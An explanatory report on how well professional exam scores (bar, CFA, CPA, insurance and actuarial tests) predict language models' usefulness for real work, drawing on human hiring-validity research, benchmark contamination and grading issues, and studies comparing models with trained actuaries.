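# Do professional exam benchmarks predict how useful language models are in insurance, finance and law?

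## Exams, work tasks and what it means for one to predict the other

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes answers, documents or code in response to instructions. Language models now pass the American bar exam, the exam for certified public accountants and all three levels of the chartered financial analyst (CFA) exam, as the accounting professor Jack Castonguay noted in Bloomberg Government's *CFA, CPA Exams Prove Valuable Skills* (2025). These results are public and easy to obtain. An insurer thinking of giving a model its claims files, or a law firm with several hundred contracts to review before a merger, would like to know how far it can rely on them. A claims file may hold a policy, photographs, a police report and letters that contradict one another, and somebody has to notice which facts are missing before anyone can decide what the policy covers.

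A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models on the same material. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the alternative as asking a model some questions and coming away with an impression. An exam-style benchmark consists of short questions with known answers, often from licensing or certification exams. *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025) describes KMMLU-Pro, a test with questions from Korean licensing exams. Its text-only, multiple-choice format is typical. A work-task benchmark asks for something a professional would deliver, such as a memo, a spreadsheet or a marked-up contract. Models often attempt these tasks as agents, working through many steps and using tools such as file search, spreadsheets and code.

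A memo has no answer key, so experts write a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria such as "identifies the governing law", and graders check the memo against it. The results can be summarized in two ways. The criteria pass rate is the average share of criteria that a model's work meets, and the all-pass rate is the share of tasks on which the work meets every criterion. The two can differ widely. A model that meets nine out of ten criteria on every task has a criteria pass rate of 90% and an all-pass rate of zero.

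### What counts as useful, and what counts as a prediction

A language model can be useful to an insurer in three ways. It can finish a task alone, such as reading a claim file and writing a coverage memo that a supervisor can sign. It can make a worker faster or better, so that an adjuster closes more files in a day, or misses fewer policy exclusions, than they would without it. Researchers call that difference uplift. Or it can improve the firm's results, for example by lowering claims costs or reducing disputes with customers. Any of these can happen without the others. A model that gets a third of its memos wrong may still speed up an adjuster who knows where to look for the mistakes, and drafting memos twice as fast gains the company little if the files then wait a week for the same medical assessor.

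An exam score might be used to predict the order of models, the level of their work or their readiness for deployment. A law firm choosing between two products needs only the order, meaning which model will do its work better. A firm that wants to know how much of a junior associate's work a model could take over needs the level, meaning how the model's work compares with a professional's. Measuring the level requires a human baseline, which is the score professionals get on the same tasks under stated conditions. Readiness, or whether the model is good enough to deploy, is harder still to predict because it depends on facts about the firm that no test of a model measures: how much harm a mistake would do, who would catch it and how well the firm does the work now.

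Even for people, the exam score that counts as ready to practise is partly a policy choice. In 2019, California's pass mark on the bar exam was 1440 on a 2000-point scale, while most states set theirs between 1330 and 1360. A candidate who scored 1400 would have failed in California but passed in most other states.

In testing, predictive validity is how well a test score predicts a later or separate outcome, such as performance at work. Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A test can have one without the other. For example, a spelling test might predict which clerks do well without measuring clerical skill.

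Rank correlation is the usual measure of how closely two tests agree on the order of models. It runs from −1 (opposite order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). Suppose five models score 95, 92, 90, 85 and 80 on an exam, and 30, 34, 25, 15 and 20 on a set of contract reviews. The top two models swap places on the reviews, as do the bottom two, and the third stays third. The standard formula takes the differences in rank (1, 1, 0, 1, 1), adds up their squares to get 4, and computes 1 − 6 × 4 / (5 × (5² − 1)), which is 0.8. The correlation is high even though no model scores above 34 on the reviews. A firm that knew only the exam scores and the correlation would have a fair idea which model to prefer, but couldn't tell whether any of them was good enough to use.

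*LegalScope* (2026) tested 28 groups of models on public legal exam questions and on tasks from real cases. The rank correlation between exam scores and scores on the Chinese cases was 0.71. The ordinary correlation, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, was 0.82. The average scores were 72.6 for exams and 73.0 for cases, but this doesn't show that the models did equally well on both, because the two scales have no common unit.

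Correlations also depend on which models are compared. If eight models finish first to eighth on an exam and, in the same order, 3rd, 1st, 4th, 2nd, 7th, 5th, 8th and 6th on work tasks, the rank correlation is 0.76 across all eight but zero among the exam's top four. This weakening of a correlation when only candidates with similar scores are compared is called range restriction. It matters to buyers because they rarely choose between a very strong model and a very weak one.

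### What exams predict about people

People trust exams partly because research on hiring gives them some reason to. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) re-examined reviews that pool many studies of hiring methods. The typical study correlates workers' results on a method such as an interview or written test with their supervisors' ratings of their work. Sackett and colleagues concluded that the field had overestimated most of these correlations because it had treated range restriction incorrectly.

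If an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test, the spread of scores among those hired is 0.60 of the spread among all applicants. This lowers the measured correlation between scores and job performance. By the standard formula, r × u / √(1 + r²(u² − 1)), where r is the true correlation and u is the ratio of the two spreads, a true correlation of 0.40 shows up as about 0.25. Earlier reviewers corrected upwards for this, but they often took the correction from studies in which the employer had hired on the test and applied it to studies of existing employees who had been hired some other way. In the studies of existing employees, the spread had barely narrowed. It stays at 0.90 or more of its original size if the employer hired on something that correlates 0.5 or less with the test and took more than one applicant in ten. Removing the excess correction cut the estimated correlation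 for general cognitive ability tests from 0.51 to 0.31.

| Hiring method | Correlation with job performance, as observed in the pooled studies | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions and scoring for everyone) | 0.28 and 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test, written for the job | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Work sample (the candidate does a piece of the job) | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.21 to 0.29 | 0.31 |
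| Unstructured interview | 0.13 and 0.21 | 0.19 |

The remaining gap between the observed and revised columns comes almost entirely from correcting for noise in the ratings. Two supervisors who rate the same worker often disagree, and Sackett and colleagues took the reliability of such ratings to be 0.60. Dividing 0.31 by the square root of 0.60 gives the 0.40 for job knowledge tests. Some personnel psychologists question the decision to leave out the range correction, and object that the pooled figure for cognitive ability ignores how complex the jobs were. Addressing either objection would raise the cognitive ability estimate again.

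A correlation of 0.40 is respectable in this field, though modest in everyday terms. At that level, test scores account for 16% of the variation in job performance. If both scores and performance follow a bell curve, about 63 of every 100 people in the top half on the test are also in the top half on the job, compared with 50 by chance.

The table's figures for knowledge tests and work samples come from separate sets of studies, on different jobs, with somewhat different corrections for noise, so they do not show that knowledge tests beat work samples. Across all 164 job knowledge studies, including some that tested knowledge irrelevant to the job, the observed correlation was 0.22. In the 59 studies whose tests covered the job in question, it was 0.31. Much of the tests' predictive power came from their fit with the job, and a licensing exam, which covers a whole profession, fits any particular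 job loosely.

The people who write licensing exams do not offer them as predictions of job performance. Kane (2009), for eight years director of research at the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which develops the multistate bar exam, held that a licence certifies a reasonable level of knowledge, skills and judgment but does not predict how well a lawyer will perform. He called competence of the tested kind "necessary but not sufficient". Knowing contract law does not make someone an effective lawyer, but a lawyer who does not know it puts clients at risk. In the same issue of The Bar Examiner, Susan Case, the conference's director of testing, described two practical obstacles to checking whether exam scores predict performance. First, there is no agreed, measurable standard of success that fits lawyers in every kind of practice. Second, candidates who fail never practise, so nobody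 can observe how they would have performed, which is the most severe form of range restriction.

Examiners rely instead on evidence about content. They survey new lawyers, and sometimes their supervisors, about which tasks come up often and matter most, and they write questions to match. McKinley and Donahue (2023), also of the bar examiners, described this procedure and placed the parts of the exam on a four-step scale from medical education: knows, knows how, shows how, does. The multiple-choice and essay questions reach "knows how", since they ask candidates to apply a rule to a short set of facts. The performance test, in which candidates receive a case file and a small library of law and draft an analysis, reaches "shows how". On the same scale, most exam-style benchmarks for models sit at "knows how" and work-task benchmarks at "shows how", and only records of a model in daily use provide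 evidence about "does".

The most direct attempt to link lawyers' test scores to their work was a study in Nevada. Researchers obtained the first-attempt bar results of 1,414 new lawyers who had taken the exam between 2014 and early 2020, and 524 of them agreed to take part. Each named supervisors, peers and a judge, who rated the lawyer from 1 to 5 on 26 skills. Lawyers who scored one standard deviation higher on the bar exam (roughly the typical gap between a candidate's score and the average) were rated about 2% higher by supervisors, 4% higher by judges and no higher by peers. The state bar's magazine, Nevada Lawyer (2023), reported that multiple-choice scores had a "negligible, although positive" relationship with effectiveness.

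That verdict is probably a little too harsh. The overall bar score alone explained no more than 12% of the variation in any group's ratings, but 12% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35, so the study does not rule out a link as strong as the raw correlation of 0.31 for job knowledge tests. The lawyers also chose their own raters, and no peer gave a rating below 2.5, which leaves little variation for any test to predict. Everyone in the sample had eventually passed the exam. Nevada's supreme court nonetheless approved a new licensing exam in May 2025 that includes supervised work with clients (Weatherford, 2025, *Nevada's New Bar Exam Trades Rote Memorization for Real-World Lawyering*).

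Shultz and Zedeck (2008), in *Identification, Development, and Validation of Predictors for Successful Lawyering*, built the 26-skill scale that the Nevada team later used, and studied how well the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, predicted those skills. They invited 15,750 students and graduates of two California law schools, of whom 1,148 took part, and collected ratings from the participants, their supervisors and their peers. In the slides of *Predicting Lawyer Effectiveness*, they reported that the LSAT correlated 0.42 with first-year law school grades but predicted only 8 of the 26 skills, two of them in the wrong direction, with a highest correlation of 0.15. A questionnaire about the participants' past experiences had correlations in the 0.2s and 0.3s with 24 of the 26. Range restriction must account for some of the LSAT's weakness, since both schools had selected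 on it, but the same restriction applied to the grades, which the test predicted much better.

Discipline is a cruder outcome, but the data cover many more lawyers. Anderson and Muller (2019), in *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar*, collected public records on 240,707 California lawyers. They had no individual bar scores, so they estimated each lawyer's score from the typical LSAT result at their law school. On their model, a lawyer who had just passed at 1440 had an 8.8% chance of public discipline over 35 years, and one who had passed at 1330 would have a 19% chance. Because every graduate of a school gets the same estimated score, the model may reflect other differences between schools, such as the clients their graduates serve. A check that did not depend on schools gave a similar result. Lawyers admitted in December, nearly all of whom had passed at the first attempt, had a discipline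 rate of 4.7% at 35 years, against 9.1% for those admitted in June, many of whom had failed before. Anderson and Muller described the predictive power of their measures as modest and did not claim that low scores cause misconduct.

Comparisons between states give weaker results. *Examining the California Cut Score* (2020) compared the pass marks of up to 48 American jurisdictions with their complaints, charges and disciplinary actions from 2013 to 2018 and found no relationship. However, states differ widely in how readily they discipline lawyers, so a comparison of pass marks could easily miss a real difference between individuals. Rozema's *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?* (2021) had a cleaner design. It studied four states that had let some law graduates practise without a bar exam and began to require one in the 1980s. Lawyers licensed without the exam faced public sanctions at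 similar rates to the others for their first ten years. Small differences appeared after that, and somewhat larger but still modest ones after twenty years. On this evidence, the bar exam does predict something about individual lawyers' later conduct, but only weakly and after many years.

### From people to models

Every figure in the previous section describes differences between people. A correlation of 0.40 among job applicants means that applicants who know more tend to do the job better. That alone is no reason to expect that a program that knows more will do the job better, or that it will do the job as well as a person with the same score.

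People who know enough to pass a professional exam tend to have other qualifications too. In most of the United States, somebody who passes the bar exam has also finished law school and satisfied a review of character and fitness. Kane stated that the exam controls only one threat to clients and leaves the others to those requirements. Years of training also tend to teach people to recognize when a question falls outside what they know, and whom to ask. Castonguay listed perseverance, critical thinking, time management and willingness to learn among the things a CFA or CPA pass signals to an employer. A model's pass implies none of these. Employers can assume that a person who passes has been through a long preparation, of which the exam covers only a sample, but the exam may be the only thing anyone has checked about a model.

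Exams also leave out what every candidate can be assumed to know. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, gave VentureBeat an example from zoology when OpenAI's GPT-4 was new: a biology test will not include a question on whether animals are born, live for a while and die, but anyone running a barnyard needs to understand that they do. An equivalent in insurance might be that a roof cannot suffer storm damage before the storm. Davis had also found that models of that period failed at elementary mathematics. Current models are far stronger, so those failures are no guide to them, but his point about exams still holds because it concerns what the tests leave out.

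A technical version of the worry concerns construct validity. Test designers look at which questions people tend to get right together and infer what trait those questions share. The strength of the link between a question and the trait is called its factor loading. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that loadings can differ for models, in which case a model's score measures something different from the same score earned by a person, and predicts less. The paper cites work on personality questionnaires, where models' answers do not vary in the patterns that people's answers do. Law exams are a very different kind of test, so their loadings may differ less, but we shouldn't assume that they match.

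Another problem is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Human exams assume that candidates have not seen the questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares a model that has met a benchmark in training to a student who received the questions beforehand, and warns against generalising from a narrow benchmark to broad occupational competence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already suspected contamination in GPT-4's exam results in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, though they considered the difference in how models and people solve problems a bigger concern. Fresh questions can deal with contamination, but not with the other differences between models and human candidates.

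The examiners' content evidence partly carries over from people to models, because the same contract law applies to a claims dispute whoever reads the file, and a model that misapplies that law on an exam may well misapply it in a memo. Separately, if larger and better-trained models tend to improve at most things together, exam scores will rank them roughly correctly on work tasks too, whatever the exam measures. The correlations in *LegalScope* are consistent with this second explanation.

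The "necessary" half of Kane's formula is less certain for models than for people. A lawyer who cannot recall the rules of evidence will struggle in court, but a model running as an agent can look up statutes during a task, so a poor closed-book exam score need not mean it will do the work badly. In LegalScope, several models with middling exam results scored competitively on the real cases.

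## What models score on professional exams

In March 2023 OpenAI launched GPT-4 and announced that it had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Models have improved so much since then that this score is out of date. The dispute about it is still useful, because researchers face the same choices with any exam, such as whom to compare the model with and who should mark the essays.

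### The bar exam

The Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use, has two halves worth 200 points each. One is a multiple-choice test of 200 questions, and the other consists of six essays and two performance tests. In late 2022 the current GPT model failed the exam, and Daniel Martin Katz, a law professor in Chicago, predicted that a model would pass the multiple-choice half within 18 months. One did so about three months later. Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Just the Beginning* recounts that Katz and three co-authors, two of them from the legal software company Casetext, released their GPT-4 result on the day the model launched. GPT-4 scored 297 out of 400, above the country's highest pass mark, Arizona's 273, according to Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*.

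The claim that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the bar exam was weaker than the claim that it passed. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the 10% figure matches a percentile chart from a February sitting in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. The same GPT-4 score gives a lower percentile when the comparison group changes.

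| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and performance tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The examiners publish no percentiles for the last two groups, so Martínez estimated them. He assumed that scores follow a bell curve, took the official average for first-time candidates, and worked out the spread from New York's pass mark and pass rate. On that curve GPT-4 is ahead of 62% of first-time candidates, and 31% score below 270, the most common pass mark. Without the 31 in every 100 who failed, GPT-4 is ahead of 31 of the remaining 69, which is 45%. (The paper's abstract gives 48%.)

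Martínez also questioned the essay marks. Official examiners use a detailed rubric for each essay, but Katz and his colleagues compared GPT-4's answers with sample answers from Maryland, and it is unclear what marks those samples had received. Official examiners also train and mark a shared set of 30 essays to check that their marks agree. Katz's team were lawyers but reported no such training, and at first they knew which answers came from the model. They later gave blinded samples to other lawyers, whose marks matched or exceeded their own. If the essays had earned nine points fewer, they would have ranked below 95% of those by people who passed. GPT-4 would still have passed, since its score was 24 points above the pass mark even in Arizona. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reported that the original researchers rejected the lower percentile.

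The multiple-choice result held up better. When Martínez repeated the test, GPT-4 got 75.6% correct, against 75.7% in the original. It got 70.9% when simply asked to answer the question and 79.5% when given worked examples and instructions about format. Among people who passed, those scores are at the 48th and 82nd percentiles.

By 2026 the leading models scored far higher than this. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on a model built at Thomson Reuters, lists multiple-choice bar scores of 95.9% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 94.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 93.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports that a model answered every question correctly on a published version of the LSAT.

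Results outside the United States arrived later and are more mixed. *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination*, published in 2026, describes the first system to pass Japan's exam in its original format, where one question can combine several statements to be judged together. Methods that split these questions into single statements did worse under real exam conditions. The researchers left the essay part for later work.

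*Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on four Indian multiple-choice exams for law school admission and judicial service, and the model beat the top human scorers on all four. Five graders each marked the model's answers and a human candidate's on three written papers, and all five gave the human the higher total, by 9 to 50 marks. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model, and a current one might well close the gap.

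### Finance and accounting

The CFA qualification for investment professionals requires three exams. Level I has separate multiple-choice questions, Level II has multiple-choice questions about case studies, and Level III has both multiple-choice and written questions. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, gave nine models 980 questions from mock exams. The table shows some of their results, in per cent, when the models were told to reason step by step.

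| Model | Level I | Level II | Level III, multiple choice | Level III, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 64 | 48 | 52 | 44 |
| GPT-4 | 81 | 70 | 66 | 58 |
| GPT-4o | 91 | 74 | 69 | 67 |
| GPT-5 | 97 | 93 | 75 | 72 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 97 | 92 | 80 | 92 |

Of the older models in the first two rows, ChatGPT failed every level and GPT-4 failed Level III. All six of the newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, passed all three levels. Their most persistent weakness was ethics and professional standards, where the best models still got about 17% to 21% of the Level II questions on those topics wrong.

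The CFA Institute does not disclose the percentage a candidate needs to pass, as *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025) points out, so researchers have to assume one. Patel and colleagues required an average of 63% across the two parts of Level III. GPT-4 averaged 62%, so it would have passed if the assumed mark had been slightly lower. The newer models' results depend much less on the assumed mark.

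Language models could pass accounting certification exams by 2023. Eulerich, Sanatizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Pass Accounting Certification Exams?*, tested ChatGPT on the American CPA exam and three other certifications. GPT-3.5 averaged 53% and failed them all. Switching to GPT-4 added 16.5 points, ten worked examples added 6.6, and access to tools added 8.9. Together, these changes raised the average to 85%, and the model passed every exam.

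### Insurance

Two Chinese benchmarks go beyond licensing questions. For *INSEva*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 items from past certification exams, regulations and the internal business records of Ant Group, the financial technology company where most of the authors work. They roughly doubled this number by rephrasing questions, putting formal terms into everyday language and reordering the answer choices. They then filtered the pool with automatic rules, votes by several language models and review by a panel of ten insurance experts, leaving 38,704 items in eight business areas.

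Only a fifth of INSEva's items come from professional exams. The rest cover tasks such as classifying diseases, interpreting policy clauses, spotting compliance breaches, identifying likely customers and advising them in conversation. But the format is still mostly that of an exam, since about 92% of the items are multiple-choice or true/false and only the customer conversations require a written answer.

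The eight models in the 2025 paper averaged between 75 and 83. Most scored about 95 on marketing tasks, though two finance-tuned models scored some ten points lower. The best score on logical reasoning, which includes actuarial calculation, was 74. Compliance scores ran from 70 to 80, but those items are true/false, so a model that guesses whenever it does not know the answer would score 80 by knowing only about 60% of the answers. In the customer conversations, models that reasoned at length covered more of the points in the reference answer but also made more claims that the supplied documents did not support. Unsupported claims are the more serious problem for an insurer, since a customer may rely on cover that the policy does not provide.

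*Design, Results and Industry Implications* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents CUFEInse, a benchmark of 14,430 questions. Insurance and actuarial faculty at the Central University of Finance and Economics in Beijing led the project. The team first asked insurers and technology companies about recurring problems in the business, then wrote the questions and had other experts review them. The questions cover five areas, each worth a fifth of the total score: insurance theory, industry knowledge, compliance, agent tasks and logical rigour. The agent tasks test steps such as choosing the inputs for a premium calculator or recommending whether to accept an applicant.

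Eleven models took the test, and their overall scores ranged from 71 to 90. Most scored below 40 on the actuarial items, including GPT-4o, which scored 30 on them but 80 overall. No model scored above 83 on writing marketing copy that complies with Chinese rules. Typical failures were promising to pay a claim as soon as the customer has a diagnosis, without mentioning the policy's exclusions, and promising a guaranteed minimum interest rate. One general model had trouble applying the product's rules for accepting applicants to a customer who had declared high blood pressure.

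More recent results are better, at least for specialised models. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control*, trained an insurance model at Ant Group that scored 90 on a slightly larger version of INSEva, including 91 on compliance and 84 on logical reasoning. Ant Group built both the test and the top-scoring model, and the team compared training mixtures by their scores in INSEva's own categories. However, the new model beat the general model of the same size by about 7 points on both INSEva and CUFEInse, a test from outside the company, so the gain probably did not come only from fitting INSEva. The general models in this comparison date from 2025, and current ones may score higher.

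### Other occupations

*Professional Certification Benchmark Dataset* (Noever and Ciolino, 2023) tested two early GPT models on questions for 1,149 professional certifications. GPT-3 passed 39% of them, with the pass mark set at 70%. The models also did well on tests for wine sommeliers and beer tasters, whose work depends on a sense of taste that the models lack.

Much stronger models score lower on a newer test. *ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) has 480 questions on 116 occupations, based on material published by licensing boards, professional societies and regulators. A program turns a passage from this material into a question with six choices, and the correct answer has to follow from the passage. Without web access, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 62% correctly, GPT-5.4 60% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 59%. The strongest models got about 78% in healthcare occupations and about 40% in office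 and administrative support.

That contrast is based on 52 healthcare questions and 23 office questions. With so few questions, the office score could easily be off by 20 points in either direction, though the gap is too wide to be chance alone. Results for single occupations are even less reliable. GPT-5.4 scored zero on the four questions for actuaries and 100% on the three for financial managers.

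The overall scores also depend on how Krishnan and colleagues chose the questions. They discarded any question that three smaller models all answered correctly, so a score of 60% does not mean that a model knows 60% of what these workers know. Many of the remaining questions ask for an exact figure or rule. One question for flight attendants is about boarding pay under a particular airline's union agreement. With web search, the leading models scored 78% to 80%. Those scores are more relevant than the closed-book ones to an employer who plans to give a model search tools.

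### What can inflate a score

The most familiar reason to doubt these scores is contamination, which happens when exam questions appear in a model's training data. Researchers test for it by comparing how the model does on questions from before and after its training data ends. When GPT-4 came out, Narayanan and Kapoor found that it could regularly solve easy programming problems published before early September 2021 and none published a week or so later. The bar essays were less likely to be contaminated, since they came from July 2022 and most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021.

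Krishnan and colleagues did the same for their questions, and 14 of the 15 models scored at least as well on material from after their training as on older material. This is weak reassurance, because the researchers could date only 219 of the 480 questions, and only three of those came after GPT-5.4's training. A recent web page may also repeat a rule that has been in force for decades.

Multiple-choice questions help a model because it can guess, or recognize an answer it could not have produced. Random guessing on three-choice CFA questions yields about 33%. Ku found that shuffling the answer choices had no meaningful effect on LSAT scores, so the models were not relying on the position of the answer. To test whether models could answer without the choices, Krishnan and colleagues removed them. Scores fell by roughly six to nine points for the three leading models, which remained the top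 three.

Written answers avoid these problems but need a grader, which is often another model. Patel and colleagues had o4-mini mark the written CFA answers, and warned that automatic graders may favour longer ones. *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025) tested 23 models on Level III, and many leading models passed whether a model or a person marked the essays. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), on a Polish exam for members of a legal appeal board, argues that human examiners remain indispensable where marks depend on the quality of legal argument.

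*LexRubric* (2026) had three models mark the same legal answers to measure how much the choice of grader matters. Each graded model's score differed by 5 to 8 points between the strictest grader and the most generous, but its rank hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored between 60 and 68 and came fifth or sixth. A buyer can therefore use an imperfect grader to find out which model writes better answers, but not to check whether a model clears a pass mark, unless it does so by a wide margin.

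### Saturation

A test is saturated when the models being compared score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. The three bar results from 2026 span 2.3 points. On a 200-question exam, a model that would get 95% right in the long run can easily score three points higher or lower depending on which questions come up, so the order of those three models could change on the next exam. Errors in the answer key add to the problem, because they may account for much of the remaining gap between the top scores and 100%.

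Saturation also hides progress, which is another case of range restriction. A model that scores 95% can gain at most five points, however much better it becomes at legal work.

A test with a low average score may still separate models poorly. On ORQA, 38% of the questions are easy enough that the 15 models together answer them correctly at least 80% of the time, and 40% are hard enough that they do so at most 20% of the time. The remaining questions, about 105, provide most of the information that distinguishes the models.

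### What a pass or a failure is worth

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objected to the exam headlines before GPT-4 appeared. In *Did ChatGPT Really Pass Graduate-Level Exams?* (2023), she took a business school question that ChatGPT had answered very well and rewrote it with a different story but the same idea. ChatGPT got the new version wrong, though a student who understood the first would be expected to manage the second. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that memorization is a matter of degree. A model that has never seen a particular question has usually seen many like it, so it can succeed with shallower reasoning than a human candidate needs. Its score is therefore poor evidence of skills that carry over to the job.

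Current models are much less fragile than the ChatGPT of early 2023. Ku found that changing the prompt did not meaningfully change their scores, although that is a less demanding test than Mitchell's rewriting. The argument about similar questions is harder to rebut with exam results, because exams resemble one another by design.

The objection applies to passes, but failures are informative in a different way. A model that gets the law wrong when a short question contains all the facts is unlikely to get it right when it must first find those facts in a long file. This is Kane's point about necessary knowledge, and it holds for models only if the exam conditions match the job. If a model fails with the same tools and documents it would have at work, that is a good reason to rule it out for tasks that depend on that knowledge.

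Since the leading models now pass most of these exams, exam scores are mainly useful for ruling out smaller and cheaper models, including those a company can run on its own computers. One such model is Fin-R1, a finance-tuned model that Zhou and colleagues describe as suitable for small and medium-sized institutions. It scored 47 out of 100 on compliant insurance marketing copy, so an insurer could reject it for that job without further testing.

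## The same models on exam questions and on work tasks

If one study gives the same models both kinds of test, differences between models cannot explain a gap between the scores. Chen, Lin and Xu (2026), in *INS-ActBench*, did this for the work of actuaries, who price insurance and estimate how much money an insurer must set aside for claims. They collected more than 100,000 exam and sample questions from 16 actuarial associations, kept 12,050, mostly recent ones that need a calculation, and sorted them into three parts.

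The knowledge part has 9,749 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer. A typical one asks for the present value of an annuity that pays 100 a year to a 45-year-old whose risk of death is above standard for the first year.

The case part has 1,149 questions about documents that describe a company and its accounts. The documents average 58,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). Several options are correct, and the model gets the point only if it picks all of them and nothing else. In one question about an airline's debts, six of the eight statements are true.

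The practice part has 636 spreadsheet tasks and 516 tasks in R, a programming language for statistics. The model writes code that fills in certain cells of a workbook or prints certain statistics. The researchers ran the code and accepted any number within 0.2% of the reference answer. If a spreadsheet task had several answer cells, its score was the share of cells that were right.

Nine models answered every question. Five people with actuarial training (one with a doctorate, three with master's degrees and one undergraduate) answered a sample of 300 questions, 100 from each part. Each person worked offline for about 20 hours with Excel, R and textbooks.

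| | Knowledge | Cases | Practice | Spreadsheet tasks only | R tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5 | 55.5 | 67.9 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3 | 56.3 | 69.2 | 67.7 | 71.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.3 | 43.9 | 61.7 | 55.2 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 87.8 | 44.6 | 57.4 | 47.4 | 69.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.1 | 43.3 | 65.4 | 60.6 | 71.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.9 | 24.8 | 47.2 | 29.5 | 69.0 |
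| Qwen3 14B | 40.4 | 21.0 | 26.0 | 2.7 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 38.1 | 20.2 | 37.7 | 16.3 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 34.7 | 16.7 | 20.4 | 1.0 | 44.4 |
| Five people | 84.4 | 79.6 | 84.9 | 79.1 | 90.7 |

### Order and level in the actuarial results

The table lists the models by knowledge score. Their ranks on practice, from the top row down, are 2, 1, 4, 5, 3, 6, 8, 7 and 9. The squared differences in rank add up to 10, so the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 10 / (9 × 80), or 0.92. An insurer could have told the strong models from the weak ones from the knowledge scores alone.

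The knowledge scores would have helped much less in choosing among the strong models. For the five best models on knowledge, the squared rank differences add up to 8, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 8 / (5 × 24), or 0.6. This is range restriction again, and with so few models the result is hard to distinguish from chance, since 21 of the 120 possible orderings of five models would give a correlation at least that high. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored ten points higher than Claude Opus 4.7 on knowledge but nearly four points lower on practice.

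Knowledge scores are even worse at predicting how high scores on the cases and practice tasks will be. One of the five people scored 70 on the knowledge questions, about the same as Kimi K2.6, but scored 77 on the practice tasks, where Kimi scored 47. The best models beat the average person on knowledge, yet all five people beat every model on both cases and practice. The lowest human score on cases was 72, and the highest model score was 56.

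Whether people or models score higher overall depends on how the three parts are weighted. If the parts count equally, the people average 83.0 and GPT-5.5 averages 72.9. If every question counts equally, the knowledge part makes up four fifths of the total, and Gemini 3.1 Pro (88.3), GPT-5.5 (87.4) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (83.6) all score higher than the people.

The R tasks hardly separate the better models. The six strongest scored between 69 and 71 on them, though their knowledge scores ranged from 71 to 95. Nearly all of the agreement between those six models' knowledge and practical scores therefore comes from the spreadsheet tasks. The people scored 91 on their sample of R tasks, so most of the tasks can be done.

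These results give little support to the idea that exam questions predict job performance better the more they resemble the job. The case questions look more like work than the knowledge questions do, but their ranking of the models matches the practice ranking no more closely (correlations of 0.92 over all nine models and 0.6 among the same five). Within the knowledge part, the 1,204 questions that need no calculation match the practice ranking more closely (0.98 and 0.9) than the calculation questions do (0.92 and 0.6). Small margins decide these rankings, so the closer match may be due to chance.

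Scores on the same concept questions are a misleading guide to how well models do on other tasks, especially for small models. Gemma 3 12B answered 67% of the concept questions correctly but only 30% of the calculation questions, and it scored 1 on spreadsheets.

### Why the models did worse on cases and practice

All-or-nothing marking accounts for part of the drop on cases. Chen and colleagues rescored those answers, giving half a point when a model selected only part of the correct set. GPT-5.5 rose from 56 to 64 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 56 to 70, which put Gemini first. No model reached the 79.6 that the people scored under all-or-nothing marking.

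The team concluded that models more often miss a correct option than choose a wrong one. That probably holds for Gemini but not for GPT-5.5. If half points went only to answers with no wrong option, GPT-5.5's 8-point gain from them means it gave incomplete answers to about 16% of the questions. It got 56% fully right, so it must have picked at least one wrong option on the remaining 28%. This matters to an insurer because a reviewer can spot a false statement in a memo more easily than an omission.

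The team sorted the failures on the practice tasks into three types. In only a few, the model produced nothing that would run. In the others, it mishandled the worksheet or its functions, or chose the wrong actuarial model or formula. The models could operate the tools but often did not turn the task into the right actuarial procedure. Short exam questions require less of this skill because they usually state which assumptions apply.

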